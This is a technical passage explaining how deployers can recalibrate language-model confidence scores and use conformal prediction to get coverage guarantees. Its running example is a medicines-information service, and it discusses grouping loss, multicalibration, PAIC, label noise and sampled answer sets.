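Y − τ(P) = (Y − m(Z)) + (m(Z) − q(P)) + (q(P) − τ(P))

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-terms. The cross-terms average to zero, because Y − m(Z) averages zero for any given Z, and m(Z) − q(P) averages zero for any given P. This leaves

E[(Y − τ(P))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[Var(m(Z) | P)] + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²]

or, in words,

squared risk = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

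The map τ appears only in the mapping error, so that is all a remapping can remove.

Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. The squared risk is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Remapping 0.9 to 0.8 removes the mapping error of 0.01 and brings ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all due to hidden information, because anyone who knows whether a question involves converting units can predict exactly which answers are wrong.

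Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, in *Beyond calibration* (2022), call this hidden information grouping loss, meaning the predictable differences in correctness among answers that share the same confidence score. It is much harder to measure than calibration because it depends on the true probability that each answer is correct, which nobody observes. Their method gives a lower bound, so a deployer can show that a score has grouping loss by finding a group of answers where the score fails, but not finding such a group is weak evidence that the score has no grouping loss.

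A strictly increasing map also leaves AUROC unchanged, as in the table of ten replies. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever a is positive, and a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression can create ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

Those ties can also lose information. Suppose scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common and have accuracies of 0, 1 and 0.5. Isotonic regression has to give the upper two scores the same value, 0.75, which adds 1/24 to the squared risk. Histogram binning with a bin for each score avoids this loss because it doesn't require accuracy to rise with confidence.

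### Maps that use more than the score

A map can recover information missing from the confidence score only if it takes a second input, such as the type of question. The medicines service could fit one Platt curve to questions about interactions and another to questions about doses. A stated confidence of 0.9 might then become 0.6 for an interaction and 0.85 for a dose. This can change how replies about interactions rank against replies about doses, so AUROC can rise.

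A deployer can form the groups automatically instead of defining them by hand. Lin and colleagues converted code revision tasks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, then clustered them and fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster. Across 14 models, this improved on a single curve, mostly for revising code in response to review comments and less for repairing bugs or security flaws. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), used graded answers to train a decision tree that splits questions into groups, then fitted isotonic regression within each group. The tree uses the model's internal representation of each question, so a deployer without the weights would need to substitute embeddings from another model.

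Each group needs its own labels. If the service splits 300 graded replies among six groups, each gets 50, which is enough for Platt scaling but probably not for isotonic regression. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the fitted temperature varied by 3% between training samples in one bucket and by 29% in another.

Separate maps also don't settle which map to use when groups overlap, as when a caller over 65 asks about an interaction. Multicalibration requires a single score to be calibrated within every listed group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures a group's error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy at each score level and weighting it by how common that level is. A score is approximately multicalibrated if this error is low for every group.

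The standard way to multicalibrate a score is to find a listed group and score level where accuracy differs from confidence, shift those scores by the gap, and repeat. Shifting the scores of a share w of all replies by a gap d lowers squared risk by wd². Squared risk starts at no more than 1, so if each correction must lower it by at least 0.001, the procedure stops after at most 1,000 corrections. With only a few hundred labels, though, many of the gaps it finds will be noise. Multicalibration also doesn't protect groups missing from the list, so a multicalibrated score can still fail on all questions that require unit conversion if nobody lists them as a group.

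A classifier can combine several signals without explicit groups. The simplest version is a logistic regression with two inputs, such as the stated confidence and the length of the reply. Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether an answer depends on the image, which they obtained by altering the image and comparing the outputs. On open-ended questions, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.771, while Platt scaling alone left it at 0.710. The average gain for stated confidence on these questions was 10.1 percentage points across eight models, but some models gained little or nothing on yes/no questions. For the medicines service, a natural equivalent of this signal is the result of checking a reply against the official leaflet.

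### Repairing a score without new labels

If callers start asking about different topics, the accuracy behind each score may change before the service has graded any of the new replies. One response is to reweight the old labels. RADAR instead uses a method called Probe-Anchored Isotonic Calibration (PAIC), which has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a classifier that predicts whether a reply is right, on the old graded replies.
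2. Run the probe on ungraded replies to the new questions.
3. Fit isotonic regression from the original score to the probe's predictions, as if they were verdicts.

Afterwards, the service needs only the map and the original score. The probe doesn't have to be accurate for individual replies as long as its errors cancel out at each score level. In the example with minutes and hours, a probe that predicts 0.8 for everything produces the best possible map. But a probe that is always 0.08 too high adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the risk, however many ungraded replies the service collects.

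Dey and colleagues tested PAIC on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on questions that changed in difficulty, task or subject. Given 500 graded old prompts and 500 ungraded new ones, PAIC had a squared risk 4.9 to 16.4% lower than that of isotonic regression fitted to the old labels. When Llama's questions changed from general knowledge and history to science, the raw score had a risk of 0.325, the old isotonic map 0.099 and PAIC 0.083. Isotonic regression fitted to new labels reached 0.082, so PAIC achieved nearly all the improvement that remapping this score could. The probe's own predictions had a lower risk, 0.054, and also beat PAIC in the other five settings.

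These probes read the model's internal activations, which a deployer with black-box access cannot do. In an experiment closer to the deployer's situation, Qwen2.5-3B judged its own answers to mathematical problems as true or false, and a Platt map fitted to 500 graded answers calibrated those judgements. On harder problems, the original confidence score had a squared risk of 0.213. PAIC, with the judgements as its probe, reduced this to 0.197, no better than the 0.196 from an ordinary Platt map fitted to the old labels. Using the calibrated judgement directly as the score gave 0.155. The extra pass took about 0.4% as long as generating the answer and its original confidence. A deployer who can run this check on every reply should use the calibrated judgement directly.

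PAIC can also increase risk. Dey and colleagues adapted Llama's map to harder mathematical problems, which lowered overall risk but raised risk on one subject, prealgebra, by 0.005. When they only reworded problems and added irrelevant details, PAIC had a higher risk than isotonic regression fitted to labelled examples of the same changes.

### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

The service shouldn't judge a repair on the replies it used to fit it, or by how well it agrees with the probe. Dey and colleagues propose a test on freshly graded replies that works like a series of bets. The service starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly stakes a fraction s of it on the new score having the smaller squared error. Let D be the new squared error minus the old one, and let δ be the largest change the repair makes to any score. D then always lies between −B and B, where B = δ(2 − δ). Each graded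 reply multiplies the money by

1 − s · D/B

If the new score is no better on average, the expected final amount of money is at most 1 unit, so by Markov's inequality the chance of finishing with 20 units or more is at most 1 in 20. The service adopts the repair if the money reaches 20 units, or 20 times the number of candidates if it tests several. Dey and colleagues run the bets with five values of s, from 0.05 to 0.9, and average the results.

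Suppose a repair changes only one score, from 0.85 to 0.6, and 60% of the replies originally scored 0.85 are right. The change lowers the squared error by 0.3625 on a wrong reply and raises it by 0.1375 on a right one, and B is 0.25 × 1.75, or 0.4375. If a bet stakes half the money, a wrong reply multiplies the total by 1.41 and a right one multiplies it by 0.84. The averaged bets typically reach 20 units after about 115 graded replies with that original score. If half of all replies have that score, the service has to grade about 230 replies in total, which would use up most of its budget on a single large correction.

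Dey and colleagues replayed the test on stored model answers. With 250 graded prompts, it adopted a beneficial change in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for a more conventional test. They estimated that neither test adopted a harmful change. Across all sample sizes, 99% of the changes the first test adopted were richer predictors rather than remappings of the score. It always kept the original score when the scores had already been recalibrated, but further remapping gained less than 0.001 there, and the test had only 25 to 100 prompts.

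### Lower risk without better decisions

A real reduction in squared risk may not improve the service's decisions. In RADAR's decision experiments, a wrong answer that gets through incurs a loss of 1 and a perfect check incurs a loss of c, so the service accepts an answer without a check when its score is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.10, that threshold is 0.9. Adapting Qwen's map to harder mathematical problems lowered its squared risk from 0.15117 to 0.15109, but it also lowered the map's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Because no score then reached the threshold, the share of answers accepted without a check fell from 73% to zero.

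In the experiment where Qwen judged its own answers, the extra evidence helped at c = 0.25. Checking everything gave a loss of 0.250 per answer, compared with 0.245 for decisions based on PAIC and 0.191 for decisions based on the calibrated judgement. At c = 0.10, none of the scores did better than checking everything.

A deployer with labels and one fixed loss function can also set a threshold directly on the raw score, without remapping it. A strictly increasing map doesn't change the order of the replies, so any threshold on the corrected score selects the same replies as some threshold on the raw one. Dey and colleagues compared thresholds on PAIC scores with thresholds fitted directly to the original score using the same number of labels. The PAIC thresholds had a higher average loss in 23 of 24 settings. Calibrated probabilities are still useful to the medicines service, because the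 loss from withholding an answer at night differs from the loss from a check during the day. With a calibrated score, it can calculate a threshold for each without fitting them separately.

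## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and to whom?

A recalibrated score gives the medicines service an estimate of how likely a reply is to be right, but no guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing the single answer with a set of answers. It uses graded examples to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called coverage, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but only on average across callers, and coverage may be much lower for some of them.

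Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because the list of possible answers is fixed. Suppose the service reduces each question about a pair of medicines to four options: no known interaction, monitor the patient, change the dose, or avoid the combination. A pharmacist has marked the right option for 99 past questions, which form the calibration set.

### From scores to a set of options

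Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, keeps the calibration examples separate from the data used to train the model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, point out that someone using a pretrained model has nothing to train, so all the labelled examples can go into calibration. The method has four steps:

1. Give each option a nonconformity score, a number for how poorly it fits the model's output. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the option.
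2. Collect the score of the right option on each of the n calibration questions and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the miss rate the service accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the service returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose that for ibuprofen and lithium the model gives 0.48 to avoiding the combination, 0.37 to monitoring, 0.10 to changing the dose and 0.05 to no interaction. The set then contains "avoid" and "monitor". If k is larger than n, there is no kth score, so the service has to return all four options. This happens with fewer than 9 examples at α = 0.1, and with fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

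The probabilities can come from log-probabilities or from repeated sampling. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes a set-up in which a program converts each sampled response into one of the options, and a deployer can then use each option's share of the samples as its probability.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws from a fixed batch. If the service picks 99 of last month's 1,000 questions at random for the pharmacist, each of the other 901 is exchangeable with those 99.

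Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the right option for the new question, and suppose that no two scores are equal. The set contains the right option exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold, which means that it is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Therefore

P(the set contains the right option) = k / (n + 1)

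Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For n = 99, these bounds are 90% and 91%, and average coverage is exactly 90/100. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the lower bound still holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound may not. Ties are common when the service estimates probabilities from ten samples, because the score then has only eleven possible values.

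The coverage proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so applying the same increasing map to all of them, as Platt scaling does, leaves the prediction sets unchanged. But choosing among several kinds of score by their results on the calibration questions invalidates the proof, because the new question was not used to make that choice. Public exam questions are also risky as calibration examples because the model may have seen them in training. If so, it may do better on them than on callers' questions, which would make the threshold too low and the sets too small.

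### What one service gets from one calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. The service draws one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months. If the 99 calibration questions happen to be easy, its prediction sets will miss the right option more than 10% of the time for as long as it keeps that threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much realised coverage, the long-run coverage of one fixed threshold, varies between calibration sets. If the questions are independent draws and the scores have no ties, realised coverage has the same distribution as the k-th lowest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The table gives the results for a 90% target.

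| Calibration examples | Threshold | Realised coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90th score | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 points | 84.7% to 94.4% | 6% |
| 299 | 270th score | Beta(270, 30) | 1.7 points | 87.0% to 92.7% | 0.5% |
| 999 | 900th score | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | under 0.001% |

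With 99 calibration examples, a service has a 46% chance of ending up below its 90% target. It can reduce this chance by using a higher threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a rule for choosing one. The threshold is the kth lowest of the n calibration scores, where k is the smallest number that a binomial count with n trials and success probability 0.9 reaches at most 10% of the time. The service can then be 90% confident that its realised coverage is at least 90%. The rule selects the 94th score out of 99, the 277th out of 299 or the 912th out of 999. Smaller calibration sets therefore need a larger safety margin, which means larger sets of options.

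Checking coverage afterwards also takes many labels. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, because the test questions add their own randomness to that of the calibration set. If the service calibrates on 99 questions and tests on 100 new ones, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points. A result of 84% would not be very surprising, even if every assumption held.

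### Why a bad model gets large sets

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. If a model gives the four options random scores, the threshold admits each option about 90% of the time, so the average set contains 3.6 options. These sets have 90% coverage but are nearly useless. A model that reliably gives the right option a high probability reaches the same coverage with sets of one or two options.

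Mistakes that the model repeats in every sample can make the answer sets especially large. Suppose the service draws ten samples per question, and on 12 of the 99 calibration questions the right option appears in none of them. Those 12 options get a score of 1, the worst possible. The 90th-lowest score is then also 1, so the service has to return all four options for every question, even when all ten samples agree.

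Set size can still be informative about individual questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues found a strong correlation between set size and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The service might show a caller the answer when the set has one option and call the pharmacist otherwise. But the 90% guarantee is for the average over all sets, and coverage can be lower for sets with one option. For example, if 70% of sets have one option and contain the right answer 87% of the time, while the others contain it 97% of the time, average coverage is still 90%.

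### Average coverage can hide a badly served group

Suppose 90% of questions are about common medicines and 10% are about rare ones. The sets contain the right option for 94% of the common questions but only 54% of the rare ones. Average coverage is

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90

The service has met its guarantee, but almost half the sets it returns for questions about rare medicines lack the right answer. A single threshold can easily cause this. If the model often gives the right option a probability below 0.15 on these questions, a threshold of 0.85 will often exclude that option.

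Marginal coverage is the coverage probability averaged over all questions. Group coverage is the same probability within a named group, such as questions about rare medicines, and conditional coverage is the probability for one particular question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found a similar gap in language models. After a conformal method removed doubtful claims, the remaining text was much less likely to be correct for subjects that probably appear rarely in training data.

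### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every question

Ideally, the sets would have 90% coverage for each individual question, whatever the distribution of questions and answers. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can guarantee this for numerical predictions when the inputs are continuous. Vovk extended the result to a fixed list of options, where sets with this guarantee must have an expected size of at least (1 − α) times the number of options. For the medicines service that is 3.6 out of four, the same as for the model that scores options at random.

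The proof compares the real world, where y is any wrong answer to a question x, with a second world that is the same except that x comes up with a tiny probability ε, and y is then the right answer. A method that guarantees conditional coverage everywhere has to include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time in the second world. But the service's calibration data can differ between the two worlds only if x is among the n calibration questions, which has a probability of at most nε. So the method must also include y in the real world with a probability of at least 0.9 − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 0.9, and the same is true of every other wrong answer.

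The theorem doesn't strictly cover written questions, because any exact wording has some positive probability, but its argument still works for rare ones. If one caller in a million asks a particular question and the service has 99 calibration examples, each wrong option must be in the prediction set with probability at least 0.8999. The problem goes away only for questions that recur often in the calibration set.

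Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker goal was achievable: 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. To aim for 99% coverage with 99 calibration examples, the medicines service would have to set its threshold at the highest calibration score.

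### Guarantees for named groups

The weaker goal is demanding because it includes every group anyone could define, even one made up of exactly the questions on which the sets fail. A service that names its groups in advance can do much better, since its calibration set will contain many examples from each. It sorts the calibration questions by group and computes a separate threshold for each group, so the original proof applies within each.

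In the example above, the threshold for rare medicines would rise until coverage reached 90%, making the sets for those questions larger. The threshold for common medicines would fall, reducing their coverage from 94% to 90% and making their sets smaller. If 30 of 300 graded questions are about rare medicines, the threshold for that group is the 28th of 30 scores, and its coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The guarantee still holds on average for a group this small, but coverage from a single calibration set can be far from 90%.

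Cherian and colleagues handle overlapping groups by building on an earlier method by Gibbs and others, which fits one threshold function to all the groups. In its simplest form, the method assigns each group a number, and the threshold for a question is the sum of the numbers for its groups. A randomized version gives exactly the target coverage in every listed group.

For the medicines service, the most important groups may be defined by the right answer. Missing "avoid the combination" is more dangerous than missing "no known interaction", and 90% marginal coverage allows the misses to concentrate on the dangerous pairs. Label-conditional conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each option, using only the calibration questions for which that option was right. A new question's set includes each option whose score is at or below that option's threshold. Vovk notes that the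 coverage target can differ between categories. The service could require 98% coverage when the right answer is "avoid", but it would need at least 49 calibration questions with that answer. With fewer, "avoid" would appear in every set.

### From missed answers to other losses

So far, every miss has counted the same. Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), replaces the miss rate with the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the sets grow. Let λ be the threshold, Lᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration question i, R(λ) the average of these losses, and B the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

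(n / (n + 1)) R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new question is then at most α.

Suppose the loss for leaving out the right option is 1 when that option is "avoid" and 0.2 otherwise. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the rule requires the calibration losses to total at most 9. That allows, for example, 4 missed "avoid" warnings and 25 less serious misses. If every miss had a loss of 1, the rule would allow 9 misses in 99, which again puts the threshold at the 90th score.

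The proof extends the earlier one. If the service knew the loss on the new question, it could find the smallest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new question at that threshold would be at most α. Since the service doesn't know this loss, the rule uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place. This can only raise the threshold, and raising the threshold never increases the loss.

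That last step fails for a loss that can go up as well as down. Suppose the service also adds 0.1 to the loss for each unnecessary option, because long lists confuse callers. Larger sets then reduce one part of the loss and increase the other. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that for some losses of this kind the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but can make the target unattainable. Returning all four options always gives a loss of 0.3 here, so the repaired loss never falls below 0.3 and no threshold meets a target of 0.1.

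*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The deployer lists candidate settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true average loss is above α. A correction for multiple testing limits the chance of approving any bad setting to δ. The deployer can then use any approved setting. The loss can rise and fall in any way across settings, and a setting can combine several choices, such as a prompt and a confidence threshold.

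Suppose the service tries 20 such combinations on 299 independently drawn graded questions, with a loss of 1 whenever a wrong answer reaches a caller. It wants 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%. The simplest correction divides the allowed 10% chance of a mistake by 20, so the service tests each combination at the 0.5% level. A combination then passes if it made at most 16 errors, compared with 22 if the service had chosen a single combination in advance. Learn-then-Test gives this confidence for the one calibration set the service has, whereas conformal risk control bounds the loss averaged over calibration sets.

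### Errors in the calibration labels

All these guarantees are relative to the labels in the calibration set. If a language model labels the questions instead of a pharmacist, the sets will contain that grader's choice at least 90% of the time. If the grader is wrong on a share e of questions, the sets will contain the correct option at least 90% − e of the time. Actual coverage of the correct option may be higher or lower than 90%, depending on the kind of mistakes the grader makes.

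Random mistakes usually make the sets too large. Suppose the grader picks an implausible option on 5 of the 99 calibration questions. Those five labels get very high scores, so they take up five of the nine places above the threshold and leave only four for correctly labelled questions. True coverage then rises to about 95%. With ten such mistakes, the threshold comes from a wrong label, and the service may have to return nearly every option.

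*SCOPE* (2026) found this pattern in a related task. Language models judged which of two responses was better, and the system accepted only judgements with enough confidence. The experiment randomly flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels, for four judges and three benchmarks. The true error rate among accepted judgements stayed below the 10% target throughout and fell as the noise increased. But the answer rate also fell, and was close to zero in many configurations when 20% of labels were flipped.

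Mistakes that the grader shares with the model are more dangerous. If both confidently choose the same wrong option, the grader marks that option as correct and it gets a low score in the calibration set. The threshold then stays low, and the prediction sets leave out the right option. With shared mistakes on 6% of questions, true coverage could be as low as 84%, and the calibration data would not reveal the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, so shared mistakes are likely when the grader is another flagship model.

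The service can allow for grading errors by choosing a higher coverage target. If the grader is wrong on at most 5% of questions, a 95% target ensures true coverage of at least 90% on average. If the pharmacist re-marks 59 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the service can be 95% confident that the grader's error rate is below 5%.

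## Can a deployer return a set of answers that contains a correct one?

When a question has four possible answers, the medicines service can compare each with a threshold. It cannot do this for free-text replies, because nobody can list every text a model might write. Instead, it has to build its sets from the replies it samples. Several replies may also be right, so for free text, coverage means the probability that the set contains at least one acceptable reply.

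### Scoring answers by how often they appear

The obvious substitute for a missing log-probability is the share of samples that give an answer. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that a deployer would need 9,604 samples to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Split conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, though, so 20 or 30 samples may order the answers well enough. The remaining difficulty is ties, because many answers appear equally often. Su and colleagues add two terms to the nonconformity score to separate them:

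score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the answer's share of the samples. H is the entropy of all the question's samples, divided by the logarithm of their number so that it lies between 0 and 1. S is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the most frequent answer, and the formula omits it for the most frequent answer itself. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a separate set of validation questions. A calibration question gets an infinite score if none of its samples contains the right answer.

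In the earlier example of ten replies about ibuprofen and lithium, six warn that lithium levels can rise, three call the combination safe, and one claims that levels fall. H is 0.90/2.30, or 0.39. With λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.1 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 for the two less frequent answers, the scores are −0.41, −0.19 and 0.01. A threshold of −0.1 would keep the first two answers. The similarity term is risky here because the embedding of "Ibuprofen lowers lithium levels" may be very close to that of the correct warning, which differs by one word but means the opposite.

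Su and colleagues compared their method with several that use token probabilities, on short factual questions answered by Llama-2-13B. The table gives the average number of answers per set.

| Questions | Target coverage | Frequency, entropy and similarity | Best method using token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| WebQuestions | 65% | 5.33 | 4.54 |
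| WebQuestions | 60% | 2.68 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.27 |

Measured coverage was within half a percentage point of the target in each case. In a test on TriviaQA at 80% coverage, the extra terms reduced the average set from nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone to 4.27 with the full score. On multiple-choice questions from 16 MMLU subjects, the method had the best or joint-best results in 12. So a deployer loses little without token probabilities, although Su and colleagues had thousands of calibration questions and the medicines service has a few hundred. They also got their smallest sets at a temperature of 0.75, a setting that Claude's current models don't accept.

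The set sizes are out of date. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) sampled GPT-4.1 ten times per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sets with a single answer contained a correct one for 95.6% of the questions. For the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, Mouzouni compared several scores at a 90% coverage target. Scoring answers by frequency reached 92.4% coverage with 1.02 answers per set, while scoring them by frequency rank reached 96.0% with 1.35. Mouzouni prefers rank because of its wider safety margin, but a deployer who needs only 90% coverage gets smaller sets from frequency.

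### A rule for when to stop sampling

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes money on the easy ones. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one reply at a time:

1. Sample a reply.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below one threshold, or if its similarity to a reply already in the set is above another.
3. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached a third threshold.
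4. Repeat until the rule stops or the budget runs out, which in their experiments happened at 20 samples.

If each sample were independently correct with a known probability of 0.3, a deployer could calculate when to stop sampling. Seven samples would include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. But the deployer doesn't know this probability, and it varies between questions, so Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds with Learn-then-Test, counting a miss whenever the set contains no acceptable reply.

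With hundreds of combinations, the simplest correction for multiple testing would be very strict. Quach and colleagues instead use part of the calibration data to order the combinations from most to least promising. They then test each combination in that order on the rest of the data, using the full significance level each time, and stop at the first failure. From the combinations that pass, they pick the one that best balances small sets and few wasted samples.

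If a deployer allows a 10% miss rate and a 5% chance of a mistake, they can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future sets will contain an acceptable reply. The proof requires questions drawn independently from one distribution, which excludes follow-up questions in the same conversation. The guarantee still holds if the grader uses exact match and rejects some acceptable paraphrases, as long as it never accepts a wrong reply, but the sets will be larger than necessary.

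Quach and colleagues used token probabilities for the quality score, but their proof also holds for other scores, so the medicines service could use the result of its check against the official leaflet. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on token probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. For radiology reports and news summaries, the counting rule gave sets of competitive size but took more unnecessary samples. For a deployer who sees only text and returns long replies, extra samples may therefore be a bigger drawback than larger sets.

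The guarantee also requires a lot of grading. Twenty replies to each of 300 calibration questions make 6,000 replies, too many for a pharmacist to read one by one. The pharmacist could write one reference answer per question and have a model check the replies against it, but the guarantee would then depend on that model's grading.

### Right answers that never appear

Suppose 5% of a model's replies to a question are right. The chance that 20 samples are all wrong is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the service needs 45 samples to bring this below 10%. If the model never gives the right answer, no number of samples is enough. When this is true of 15% of questions, sets of sampled answers can contain a correct one for at most 85% of questions, whatever score and threshold the service uses. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the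 matchability ceiling.

A deployer can tell from the calibration set when a target is too high for sampled answers to meet. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold becomes infinite if ten questions have no acceptable sample, and then no set of sampled answers meets the target.

Mouzouni's results include three such cases. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4.1 failed all 20 attempts on 26.8% of the problems. Its answer sets contained a correct answer for 70.7% of problems, against a target of 90%. Coverage also fell short on film recommendations (79.2%) and MMLU (83.8%), and Mouzouni accepts that the 90% guarantee does not apply to any of the three. The shortfall was avoidable on film recommendations and MMLU because both are multiple-choice. A deployer can list all the options and give those the model never chose a frequency of zero, so that large enough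 sets always reach the target.

(Another part of the same study gives 97.9% as GPT-4.1's coverage on MMLU. This cannot refer to all the questions. The most frequent answer was right about 80% of the time, and the sets held 1.11 answers on average, so second answers could add at most 11 points. The higher figure probably leaves out questions that the model never answered correctly.)

### Predicting how many samples a question needs

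Conformal Language Modeling answers every question if it finds valid thresholds and none if it doesn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), a method that can answer some questions and abstain on others. GPS reduces the problem to predicting K, the position of the first acceptable reply in a series of samples. If none of the M samples in the budget is acceptable, K is set to M + 1.

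A small model first estimates the probability f that a single sample will be right, using only the question. If f were exact, a right reply would appear with probability at least 1 − α within

q = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉

samples. Because f is only an estimate, GPS measures how far K exceeds q on each calibration question, counting zero when it doesn't. It takes the conformal threshold of these excesses and adds it to q for every new question. If the total is more than M, the system abstains. Otherwise it draws that many samples and returns all the distinct ones.

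For example, suppose α is 0.1, the budget is 20 samples and the correction is 2. A common question with f = 0.5 has q = 4, so the service draws 4 + 2 = 6 samples. A rare question with f = 0.1 has q = 22, so the service abstains because the 24 samples required exceed the budget.

Shahrokhi and colleagues tested GPS on GPT-4o-mini, which found a right answer within 25 samples for about 85% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem until the target dropped to 80%, and on some until it dropped to 75%. It abstained at these targets below 85% partly because its quality and similarity filters sometimes discard right answers. At a target near 90%, GPS still returned a set with a right answer for at least 45% of the questions in MATH, GSM8K and TriviaQA. For these results, GPS estimated f from the internal activations of Phi-2, a small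 open model that read the same questions, so the approach works without GPT-4o-mini's weights. GPS did less well on a programming task for which it had only 150 training examples. The medicines service would have a similar problem, since it would have to divide its few hundred graded questions between training and calibration.

In these comparisons, an abstention counts as covered, as if the system had returned every possible text. A service could therefore reach 90% coverage by abstaining on 90% of questions at random. When samples contain a right answer for 85% of questions, a service with a 90% target must abstain on at least 5% of them, and 5% is enough only if every abstention falls on a question whose samples contain no right answer. If it chooses at random, it must abstain on a third of all questions, because each abstention has only a 15% chance of replacing a failure.

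### Estimating what the samples have missed

GPS makes its decision before it sees any replies, but the replies themselves contain evidence about what is missing. If ten samples give ten different answers, an eleventh will probably be new. If all ten agree, it probably won't. The probability of answers that have not yet appeared is the missing mass, and statisticians usually estimate it with the Good–Turing formula:

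missing mass ≈ N₁ / t

Here t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, uses this estimate in a method called Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ). The method adds the label "everything else" to the possible answers to stand for all texts the model has not produced. A set that includes this label covers the right answer even if no sample contained it, but gives the user little information.

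They also derive that one more sample would reduce the missing mass by about 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. Suppose ten samples give five distinct answers, with counts of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The missing mass is about 0.2, and an eleventh sample would reduce it by about 0.04. CPQ keeps sampling while this reduction is above a cut-off, which the deployer sets to keep the average number of samples within budget.

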